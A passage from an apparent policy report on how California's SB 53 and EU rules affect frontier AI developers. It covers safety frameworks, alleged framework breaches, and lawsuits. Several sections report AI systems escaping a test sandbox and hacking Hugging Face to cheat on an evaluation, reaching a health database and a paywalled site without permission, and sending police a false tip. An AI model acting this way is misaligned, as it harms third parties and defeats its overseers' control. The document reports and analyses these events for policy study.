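| Amazon | Published by March 2025 | Unchanged | No new labelled version by July | Signed | Revenue high enough, computation undisclosed |
| Nvidia | Published by March 2025 | Unchanged | No new labelled version by July | Not among the first signatories in August 2025 | Revenue high enough, computation undisclosed |
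| Cohere | Published by March 2025 | Unchanged | No new labelled version by July | Signed | Probably not |
| Mistral | None | None | None by June | Signed | Probably not |
| Z.ai | None | None | None by June | No public position | Unclear |
| Alibaba | None | None | None by June | No public position | Revenue high enough, computation undisclosed |
| DeepSeek | None | None | None by June | No public position | Unclear |

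Amazon's and Nvidia's responses are hard to interpret. The companies may not have trained a large enough model for SB 53 to apply, they may think their 2025 documents already satisfy it, or they may be breaking the law. According to Ziosi and colleagues, one of the choices California faces in implementing the act is which companies the rules should cover.

### Grades before and after SB 53 took effect

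Two editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* allow a rough comparison before and after SB 53 took effect. The Winter 2025 edition used evidence up to 8 November 2025, about eight weeks before that date, and the Summer 2026 edition used evidence up to 3 June 2026, five months after it.

For each edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on every company and sent it to a panel of outside experts. The experts graded the companies from A to F in up to six areas, and the institute averaged the grades, counting an A as 4 and an F as 0. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and not all of them graded every area. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

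Eight experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in the winter edition, and seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in the summer edition. Six experts served on both panels. The summer edition added Mistral and two indicators covering serious incidents and military use.

| Company | Safety frameworks, winter | Safety frameworks, summer | Information sharing, winter | Information sharing, summer | Overall score, winter | Overall score, summer |
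|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | A- | B+ | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | B | B- | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | B- | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D- | D+ | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | D+ | D | C | D | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | C- | D | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | F | D- | D+ | D | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek | F | F | C- | D- | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | F | – | D- | – | 0.33 |

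Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The grades are not enough to conclude that SB 53 improved one company and failed with the other.

xAI's grade for its framework fell from D+ to D although the experts were looking at the same document. The summer evidence lists xAI's framework of August 2025 and overlooks the version xAI wrote for SB 53 in December. Alibaba's grade rose from F to D- although it still had no framework, because reviewers gave it some credit for having a dedicated safety team. Differences this small can evidently arise without any change in what a company publishes.

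The summer panel may also have been stricter. Seven of the eight companies graded in both editions scored lower overall in the second. The three Chinese companies lost 0.30 points on average, so perhaps only part of xAI's 0.52-point fall was due to its own actions.

One of the ten indicators behind the information-sharing grades is whether a company answered the institute's own questionnaire, which no law requires. xAI answered it for the winter edition but not for the summer one, and Meta did the reverse, which probably explains some of the movement in their grades. Other indicators include a company's position on AI legislation and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, so the grade measures political positions as well as disclosure.

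### xAI: a small revision for California and a large one for Europe

xAI is the clearest late adopter among the companies SB 53 covers, because it had only a draft framework until August 2025. The Seoul pledge is the best explanation for that draft. xAI published it in February 2025, when the Seoul deadline fell, and SB 53 contained no framework duty until July.

The final version is harder to explain. It is dated 20 August 2025, less than three weeks after the European duties began and six weeks after Wiener announced the Californian ones. xAI had also just signed the safety and security chapter of the European Code. Critics were complaining that the model card for Grok 4 was late, and xAI published it at about the same time as the framework. Any of these pressures could have prompted xAI to publish the framework, and it was also six months late in keeping its Seoul promise.

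The December version of xAI's framework states on its first page that it complies with SB 53, and reproduces the act's definition of catastrophic risk in a footnote (xAI, 2025). But the law changed little of the content. Zhu's comparison of successive frameworks found only nine material changes from the August text. xAI kept its rule that a model can be released only if it answers fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry, along with a much looser limit on dishonesty. For cyberattacks, it still relied on its basic policy of training models to refuse harmful requests, reasoning that outside tests had found its models less capable than a human professional.

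The next revision, shortly before European enforcement began, was much larger, with 44 material changes by Zhu's count. xAI (2026) takes much of its structure and terminology from the European Code. It added harmful manipulation, so that the framework now covers all four risks that the Code tells signatories to assess. xAI also committed itself to:

- a full assessment of systemic risk at least once a year
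- monitoring models after release
- a written security goal that names the kinds of attacker it must protect against
- developing, releasing or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable

The last of these partly answers the summer index's criticism that nothing in xAI's framework connected a failed test to a decision about release. But in the same revision, xAI removed both numerical limits and stopped naming the tests it uses. The December version had named four for weapons and hacking alone. Outsiders therefore have fewer specific claims to check, although the framework now covers more subjects.

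This fits the prediction that companies would respond more to Europe's rules than to California's, but it does not prove that the larger European fines were the reason. The Code's requirements for a framework's contents are also much more detailed than SB 53's, so a company that took both laws equally seriously would have more to rewrite for Europe.

Public pressure seems to have had less effect on xAI after August 2025. The winter reviewers asked it to allow more testing before release and give outsiders a larger role. By the summer, xAI had stopped answering the questionnaire, and reviewers found "gaping holes" in its risk assessments, including a lack of data on whether its models could automate AI research.

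xAI has also been more willing to write about safety than about its data. It did not sign the Code's chapters on transparency and copyright, and called the copyright provisions overreach. This is consistent with its lawsuit against California's training-data law. A safety framework written in general terms reveals little that a competitor or a copyright lawyer could use.

### Meta: a new framework without the European Code

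Meta published its first framework under the Seoul commitments, so it was not strictly a late adopter. But in late 2025 the framework seems to have had little connection to the documents Meta released with its models. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that Meta had not updated the system card for Llama 4 Maverick, then its flagship model, to reflect changes in the framework.

By June 2026 Meta had a new flagship model, Muse Spark, and a new safety framework. The summer reviewers credited Meta with more internal and external testing and with strong analysis of how its models could cause harm. They gave the company a higher grade even though the new framework softened its promise not to release high-risk models.

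Meta's new framework shows signs of SB 53's influence. Meta says it will regularly assess the catastrophic risks of using its models internally and, "as appropriate", send the authorities a summary, much as SB 53 requires. The three risks Meta treats in detail (cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control) closely match the act's definition of catastrophic risk.

Meta's framework leaves out harmful manipulation, which the European Code covers and SB 53 does not. Meta declined to sign the Code in July 2025, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI signed at least the safety chapter, and all three now cover manipulation. OpenAI also signed the Code, but its Preparedness Framework has no category for manipulation. This is weak evidence because it covers only five companies, but it suggests that signing the Code affects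 which risks a company writes about. Meta still has to comply with the AI Act, so it may address manipulation in documents that only the AI Office sees.

The Seoul pledge is a poor explanation for a revision made fourteen months after the pledge's deadline, and public pressure is a more plausible one. The winter edition of the index had advised Meta to answer the questionnaire and improve its evaluations, and Meta did both. But Meta had also reorganised its AI work under new leadership in 2025, which could have produced a new framework without any outside pressure. SB 53 best explains the summaries to the authorities, but not the whole document. For example, Meta also promised to publish a specification of how it intends its models to behave, which the act does not require.

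Reviewers still thought the framework was weak on enforcement. It gives the board no power over decisions to deploy a model and does not disclose some thresholds. Meta told the institute that it had put most of the framework into practice, but outsiders have no other evidence of this.

### Mistral: giving a regulator a document without publishing it

Mistral, the leading European developer, came last in the summer index. It had promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025 and had not published one sixteen months later. The institute called it a "dissonance" that Europe leads in regulating AI safety while its top company scores badly.

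The European rules may partly explain this. Mistral has signed the whole Code, which requires developers to show their full framework only to the AI Office. Mistral could therefore have sent the AI Office a complete framework and still received an F from reviewers who saw only public documents. By contrast, SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish its framework "clearly and conspicuously" on its own website, as Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) explains.

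The AI Office can check Mistral's framework against the company's records, but researchers and customers cannot compare it with Mistral's conduct. Under SB 53, anyone can compare a developer's framework with its conduct, but the state cannot inspect the developer's records.

The public record gives little reason to think that Mistral has a strong safety framework it is keeping private. An unpublished framework would not explain the company's F for risk assessment or its models' poor results on safety benchmarks. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has also said that warnings about extreme AI risks are often "distraction tactics".

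xAI and Mistral both made the Seoul pledge and signed the European safety chapter, but only xAI is subject to California's publication duty under SB 53, and only xAI has published a framework. Comparing them doesn't isolate the law's effect, because xAI had already published a framework before SB 53 required one.

Cohere is a better match for Mistral. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that both are probably too small for SB 53, because outside estimates put their models below its computation threshold. Both also made the Seoul pledge and signed the Code. Yet Cohere published a framework on time and Mistral did not, so a company's own choices can matter even when its promises and legal duties are much the same. Publishing required little of Cohere, whose framework scored lowest of the twelve that SaferAI's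 researchers assessed.

### Chinese developers

Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had no published framework in either edition of the index. Z.ai had promised one when it signed the Seoul commitments, which Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed. All three have signed a Chinese state research institute's safety commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic".

SB 53 does not exempt foreign companies, because its thresholds depend on computation and revenue rather than location. Alibaba's revenue is far above the threshold, so the act appears to cover the company if it has trained a large enough model. California would probably find the act harder to enforce against Alibaba, which is based in Hangzhou, than against a company in San Francisco.

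By June 2026, Z.ai had not published a safety framework, despite the Seoul pledge, public criticism and the winter edition's recommendation that it publish one in full. It has still been more open than the other two companies. It answered the institute's questionnaire both times and allowed outside evaluators to publish their results uncensored. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed the call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be developed safely.

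Chinese law requires these companies to label AI-generated content and report certain incidents, and the winter reviewers praised practices that followed from such rules. No Chinese law requires them to publish a framework for catastrophic risk. Their record is consistent with developers disclosing little beyond what their home government requires. With only three companies, though, other explanations are possible, such as official discouragement of publicity. According to the Future of Life Institute, Reuters has reported that Beijing told DeepSeek not to speak to the media without approval.

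### What the thresholds leave out

SB 53's revenue test is based on the preceding calendar year, so a company whose revenue grew from $100 million in 2025 to $2 billion in 2026 would not need a framework until January 2027, however dangerous its models were. A new laboratory with billions of dollars in investment but no product to sell could train one of the world's most capable models without ever needing a framework. Both companies would still have to publish basic transparency reports and report critical safety incidents.

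Anthropic has praised SB 53 for sparing smaller companies "unnecessary regulatory burdens". Americans for Responsible Innovation and other critics have focused on the act's lack of minimum standards, but its exemptions for smaller companies could matter more as cheaper training lets more companies without large revenues build dangerous models.

Europe's threshold for systemic risk is ten times lower and has no revenue test, so it covers more small and foreign developers. Elsewhere the rules are weaker. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions with no frontier developer, counting the European Union as one. They found only 22% of the relevant provisions were legally binding, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models. The sample includes Canada, so Cohere had no legal duty at home to evaluate its models when it published its framework.

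European rules could still influence developers elsewhere if companies find it easier to follow one standard everywhere. Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing views. One is that a company can sell the same model worldwide but give full documentation only to Europeans, because paperwork is cheap compared with training a model. The other is that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and making a separate version for each market would cost too much.

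xAI's June 2026 framework is evidence that European rules can spread. It is a single public document, so Californians now read a text written largely in European terms. Anthropic and OpenAI show that companies can also separate their legal documents from their voluntary ones.

No developer appears to have withdrawn or delayed a model in California because of SB 53, and public figures on the cost of complying are hard to find. Writing the document probably costs little for a company with $500 million in revenue, especially if it can adapt an existing framework, as xAI did with nine material changes. Security is much more expensive, but SB 53 only requires a company to describe its security, not to reach a particular level. OpenAI said that stronger protections for training and testing its models had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for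 more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). But it adopted those protections after its own models had broken into another company's systems.

California may narrow the exemptions. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), a press release of 18 November, announced recommendations for baseline standards that the state would set and "all AI companies" would have to follow. If legislators take that phrase literally, small developers would face substantive safety requirements for the first time. The burden on them would be a more serious objection to the new standards than it is to SB 53.

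### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI opposed California's earlier safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. The Future of Life Institute records "no public stance" from OpenAI on SB 53, but in August 2025 the company urged Governor Newsom in a letter to align California with federal and international rules instead of adding requirements. It argued that large firms can absorb the costs but early-stage teams often cannot.

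In a post on 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. It said the law should require developers to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or obtaining confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

The obvious explanation is what had happened the month before. Two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to find information that would help them cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI then found that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the company's critical threshold for cyberattacks, and paused some internal work on Astra until the company had better security. These events showed that a model can do harm before its release, when SB 53 does not yet require a transparency report, and OpenAI's proposal addressed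 this problem.

However, OpenAI had begun to change its position before the attack. By early June it had endorsed the Illinois bill, which went further than SB 53 by requiring independent audits. OpenAI said states needed a common baseline. By then California's law was in force and New York had copied most of it, so supporting similar state laws may have seemed the best way to avoid conflicting ones. The attack may better explain what OpenAI asked for in August than why it had stopped opposing state laws.

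Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, gave Quiroz-Gutierrez a less flattering explanation. He said new requirements would force competitors to spend more on safety staff and monitoring, creating a regulatory "moat" around companies that can already afford them. OpenAI made much the same argument in 2025, when it was opposing regulation. Kimura also thought the protections might be necessary, and that both explanations could be true. His company might benefit from stricter rules, which would increase demand for AI control systems.

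The moat explanation depends on which companies the new duties would cover. If California kept the present thresholds, the start-ups Kimura worries about would be exempt, and the extra costs would fall on companies such as Google, Meta and xAI. These companies can afford monitoring, but those that have not yet built it would have to spend money that OpenAI has already spent. OpenAI would gain some advantage even if its concern about safety is sincere. It could also monitor its models without worrying that less careful rivals were saving money and moving faster.

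OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the Illinois bill, but OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman also co-founded Leading the Future, a political group that opposes what it calls burdensome regulation, including requirements to test models before release. The group has raised more than $125 million since mid-2025. OpenAI says it does not fund such groups directly. Google and Meta have been more consistent, since a trade association they both belong to opposed the bill.

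OpenAI's request does not show which motive mattered more, because either would lead it to ask for monitoring it already does. Its response to the November recommendations would be better evidence. These include letting the state order the shutdown of a dangerous model and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Those powers would constrain OpenAI at least as much as its rivals, so its support for them would be hard to explain as an attempt to gain an advantage.

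## Whether companies follow their frameworks now that they are enforceable

Since 1 January 2026, Californian law has required large developers to follow their safety frameworks. Outsiders can check few of the promises in those frameworks, so there is little evidence on whether developers keep them. The evidence is mainly one scoring study that predates the laws, a few alleged breaches, and a lawsuit over an attack that OpenAI's models carried out in July.

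### Adherence before the laws

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including promises to test their models, protect model weights and report on their models' limits. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) used a rubric to score each company on public evidence that it had kept them. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was a little over half. For protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

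These scores measure what companies disclosed about their conduct. A company with excellent security that published nothing about it would have scored zero. Nobody appears to have repeated the scoring for the promises that SB 53 made binding, so there is no before-and-after measure of adherence.

xAI failed more clearly in August 2025. Its new framework barred the release of any model with a dishonesty rate above 50% on MASK, a test of honesty. According to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 about a week later, although its rate was 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that such models arguably pose a greater risk of loss of control, because they often act as agents. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, had a rate of 49%, just under the limit.

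California had not yet passed SB 53, so xAI risked only its reputation. xAI's limit was one of the few promises that an outsider could check by comparing two numbers. It later became legally binding, but only for six months, until xAI removed it in June 2026.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the "ambiguous" clause

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came in the law's sixth week and concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that The Midas Project, Gallagher's watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards.

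OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the model card and believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

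OpenAI has to be right on two points for this defence to work. The first is what the clause means. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher reports that the AI safety commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. She also notes that OpenAI acknowledged deep in the model card that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

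The second point is whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI says it has no definitive way to measure this, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project objects that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution, but it did not take the same approach to its uncertainty about autonomy and concluded that the extra safeguards were unnecessary.

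The accusation is plausible, but no court or regulator has ruled on it. OpenAI's claim of ambiguity would probably help it more against a charge of misleading the public than against a charge of breaking its framework, because only the first has a good-faith exemption.

OpenAI could easily have avoided the dispute by rewriting the clause before the release, as SB 53 allows. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. But the model card's explanation suggests that someone at OpenAI had compared the release with the framework and noticed the problem. The new legal duty may have prompted that check, even though it did not delay the model.

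California's Attorney General has announced no action over the case. His office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

### The Gemini 3 Deep Think update

Google's case began a week later, on 12 February, when it updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer reasoning about each answer. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, while the standard Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google promises fresh evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

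The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that further safety evaluations by Google had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model since the update, and that Google had spent the week citing the older model's evaluation.

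Extra reasoning time can raise a model's score without any change to the model, so the jump in the score is not conclusive. But an improvement this large seems to count as "a material increase in performance" whatever its cause.

If Google did run the additional evaluations, it may have kept this promise, because the clause doesn't commit it to publishing them. The more serious problem would then be SB 53's separate deadline for transparency reports, which, if Gallagher's inference is right, Google missed by a week.

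### Why the accusations do not give a rate of compliance

The three accusations fit the prediction that alleged breaches would mostly concern promises that could delay a release. To keep those promises, xAI would have had to hold its model back, OpenAI to build more safeguards, and Google to finish its paperwork before release. But all three accusations come from the Midas Project, which compares companies' releases with their policies. This method will mostly find problems with releases and has little chance of revealing that a company skipped an internal security review.

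The cases also don't show how often companies break their promises. Suppose large developers made 40 significant releases in a year and outsiders made two well-founded accusations. If outsiders notice every breach, the developers broke their frameworks in 5% of releases, but if outsiders notice only one breach in five, there were about ten breaches, or 25%. Nobody knows the detection rate, and some accusations may be wrong.

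It is also easier to catch a company breaking a precise promise, and xAI was caught in 2025 because it had published a specific number. A developer that made ten testable promises and kept nine would therefore look worse than one that promised only to act "as appropriate".

The 2026 cases are harder to judge than xAI's because OpenAI and Google each offered a reading of the rules under which they had complied, whereas xAI released a model that scored far above xAI's own limit. Companies may have become more careful once breaches were illegal, or they may only have become better at preparing a defence. Three cases at three companies are too few to show which.

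They show, more narrowly, that a company can be credibly accused of breaking a binding framework, keep selling the model, and go at least nine months without a public ruling.

### The Hugging Face attack and the duty to report

The attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face in July 2026 tested a different part of SB 53, the duty to report critical safety incidents. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. The company had been measuring how well they could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains why the act probably did not require OpenAI to tell the state. OpenAI lost control of its models, but the attack injured nobody and the known damage is far below $1 billion. The only kind of critical safety incident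 that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer, and the act excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour.

KQED reads this exclusion as covering OpenAI's evaluation. That reading is open to challenge, because OpenAI designed the test to provoke hacking inside a closed environment and, by KQED's own account, nobody had told the models to leave it or to break into another company's servers. Even if the exclusion did not apply, the state would have to show that the models had deceived OpenAI and that their behaviour materially increased catastrophic risk. California judged that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

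Even if the reporting duty had applied, it might not have produced an earlier warning. OpenAI would have had 15 days from discovering the incident to report it, and it went public five days after Hugging Face did. A spokesperson also said the company had contacted law enforcement and other authorities. The larger problem was that OpenAI did not know what its models were doing. It could not have reported the incident before connecting the intrusion to its own testing, which happened days after Hugging Face had detected and stopped it.

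The threshold matters more for incidents that no victim has made public. In November, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* stated that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state learned this from its own investigation. OpenAI's agents had also gained access to an Australian government health database in June, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

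Other companies have had similar incidents. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a private lawsuit against five developers, lists several. In one, an Anthropic model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. In another, Anthropic's Claude got past a paywall to reach vote-count data from Georgia. As the complaint describes them, neither incident would come close to SB 53's thresholds for harm.

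The European rules may have been stricter in this case. Under the EU Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, companies should report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model to the AI Office within five days of learning that the model was involved. Such breaches include cyberattacks, even those that injure no one. The report would be confidential, so the public does not know whether OpenAI made one. It is also uncertain how far the duty extends to unreleased models.

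Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered the law strong but the work unfinished. Pho reports that by September he was saying Governor Newsom should have accepted the earlier, broader bill.

### Whether the model had reached "Critical"

OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework potentially required much more of the company than SB 53's reporting rule did. The framework has a "Critical" level above "High". A model reaches it in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. OpenAI promised to halt further development of such a model until it had worked out what safeguards and security would be adequate.

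OpenAI gave Astra this rating in August. The dispute is over whether the unreleased model involved in the July attack had already reached that level. If it had, OpenAI should have stopped developing it earlier.

There is a fair case that it had. While trying to do well on a test, the models found a previously unknown flaw in OpenAI's own systems, moved between machines until they reached the internet, and broke into another company. They devised these steps themselves. In the lawsuit, the California Attorney General describes OpenAI's models as able to find new vulnerabilities, break down defences quickly and carry out cyberattacks autonomously, which is close to the framework's definition.

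The case against depends mostly on the word "hardened", which OpenAI's definition uses for the targets. Hugging Face is a commercial platform, not a power grid or a bank, and the models got in partly by using stolen credentials. Hugging Face also caught them. One attack does not show that a model could break into "many" critical systems, as the first part of the definition requires. More than one model took part, so the attack does not show what any of them could have done alone.

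The framework does not define these words precisely enough to settle the argument, and OpenAI makes the decision. The rating is one of the most disruptive a company can give its own model, because it stops work, so OpenAI faces the same pressure that Karnofsky described at Anthropic. OpenAI's pause in some of its work on Astra suggests that the promise had some effect, though only after an attack made the danger obvious.

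Even if OpenAI's Preparedness Framework committed it to stopping earlier, California might not be able to enforce that commitment. If the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 is now OpenAI's legal framework, breaching the Preparedness Framework would not in itself violate SB 53's duty to comply. The state would have to find an equivalent commitment in the newer document or argue that OpenAI had misled the public about following the older one.

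### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September and sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, and neither the caption nor the opening paragraphs mention SB 53. Press accounts of the suit, including *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026), don't mention it either.

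The state makes two main accusations. The first is that OpenAI endangered the public by using a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. The California Attorney General calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. The second is that OpenAI deceived the public. It had repeatedly said that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, but according to the state it "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept experimenting after it had evidence that its safeguards were inadequate.

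This second accusation is about adherence. If OpenAI included the policies it allegedly broke in the framework SB 53 requires, which must cover internal use of models, the same facts could support a claim under SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent practices, so the state could also try to argue that a violation of SB 53 is an unlawful practice.

Bonta had practical reasons to prefer the older laws. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines, capped at $1 million per violation. In this suit the state wants civil penalties, but it also wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it works and to give up profits from the risky practices, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). A nuisance claim doesn't depend on what OpenAI had promised, so the state avoids another argument about ambiguous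 wording.

The choice of laws matters for judging how much writing frameworks into law has added. If a court accepts the deception claim, that would show that California could already punish a company for misrepresenting its safety practices before SB 53, much as the FTC has done with privacy policies. SB 53 would still help by requiring companies to publish detailed statements that a prosecutor can compare with their conduct.

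OpenAI denies that it has been careless or secretive. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General and would continue to do so.

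The state describes this cooperation differently, saying that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI withheld details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". These allegations are untested. If they are accurate, the lack of inspection powers in SB 53 hampered California, because it had to rely on its general powers after the event and then go to court.

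Private groups have also sued under other laws, because only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's penalties. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The suit relies on California's computer crime law and on a law, in force since January, that stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026).

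Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits brought the second case on 12 November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The plaintiffs want court orders under the Unfair Competition Law and argue that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent further harm. Their argument would apply even to a company that followed its framework perfectly, because they allege that the whole industry builds systems it cannot control.

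### Whistleblowers and the OpenAI dismissals

Employees can see breaches that outsiders cannot, so SB 53 depends heavily on their willingness to report them. In the most prominent dispute so far, OpenAI announced on 9 October 2026 that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

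OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the outside testing group, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

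The public evidence is not enough to decide between these accounts. But even if the researchers are right, SB 53 might not protect them. As safety researchers, they are probably among the employees it covers, but it protects only reports made to certain recipients, and METR is not one of them. A protected report must also concern a violation or catastrophic danger, and a complaint that a test was poorly designed probably would not qualify.

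The researchers would have a stronger claim if they had raised such a danger with managers and could show that this contributed to their dismissal. The burden of proof would then shift to OpenAI. None of the three appears to have brought a public claim under the act.

The effect on other employees may matter more than the legal outcome. If staff at AI companies now avoid discussing problems with evaluators, outsiders will find it harder to learn whether companies follow their frameworks. Some people still appear to speak openly. The California Attorney General quotes a warning from current and former OpenAI employees that rapid progress could lead to an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

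The number of people who have used SB 53's protection confidentially is unknown. From 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual report with anonymised information about the employee reports his office has reviewed.

### The enforcement record so far

| Means of enforcement | Public record in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services | No totals yet; first annual report due in 2027 |
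| Penalties under SB 53 | None announced |
| Whistleblower claims under SB 53 | None known |
| Other Californian laws | State lawsuit against OpenAI; two lawsuits by nonprofits |
| EU AI Office | Requests for information from 24 August; no fine announced |

The absence of penalties has several possible explanations. Companies may be complying, or they may be breaking promises without being detected. The Attorney General may be investigating in private, or may not think SB 53's small fines are worth his lawyers' time. The suit against OpenAI suggests that the state is willing to confront a leading developer.

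The incident totals that California publishes will be hard to interpret. A count of zero could mean that models are safe, that developers did not report incidents, or that the thresholds exclude nearly everything that has happened so far. A high count could come from one conscientious company. Because the totals will be anonymised, readers will not be able to tell which developers report incidents and which do not.

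Enforcement in Europe began only four months ago, so the absence of fines is not surprising. The first large fine under the EU's data protection law, €50 million against Google, came about eight months after that law took effect. The AI Office could use its inspection powers to discover a broken promise without waiting for a leak or an attack. Its requests for information do not imply that it suspects a breach, and a company could fix a problem in response without the public hearing of it.

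## Independent audits of safety and security, voluntary and compulsory

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer follows its safety framework, because most of the evidence is inside the company. An independent auditor could examine it. SB 53 doesn't require an audit and Illinois won't require one until 2028, yet in autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside researchers work inside the company. Experience with audits of hiring software and company accounts suggests that compulsory audits achieve little if companies can decide for themselves whether they need one, and more if an outside body writes the standard and supervises the auditors.

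### What an audit can establish

"Audit" can refer to several kinds of examination. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test, before each release, whether the new model can help with biological weapons, and to add safeguards if the model exceeds a set score.

- In a policy audit, the auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework. Did staff run the test before the release date, record the score and add the safeguards? The auditor can catch a skipped step, but does not ask whether the test was any good.
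- In a standards audit, the auditor compares the company's practice with requirements that somebody else wrote, as the certification firm did when it assessed Anthropic against ISO 42001. Readers can then compare companies, but a certificate means no more than the standard behind it.
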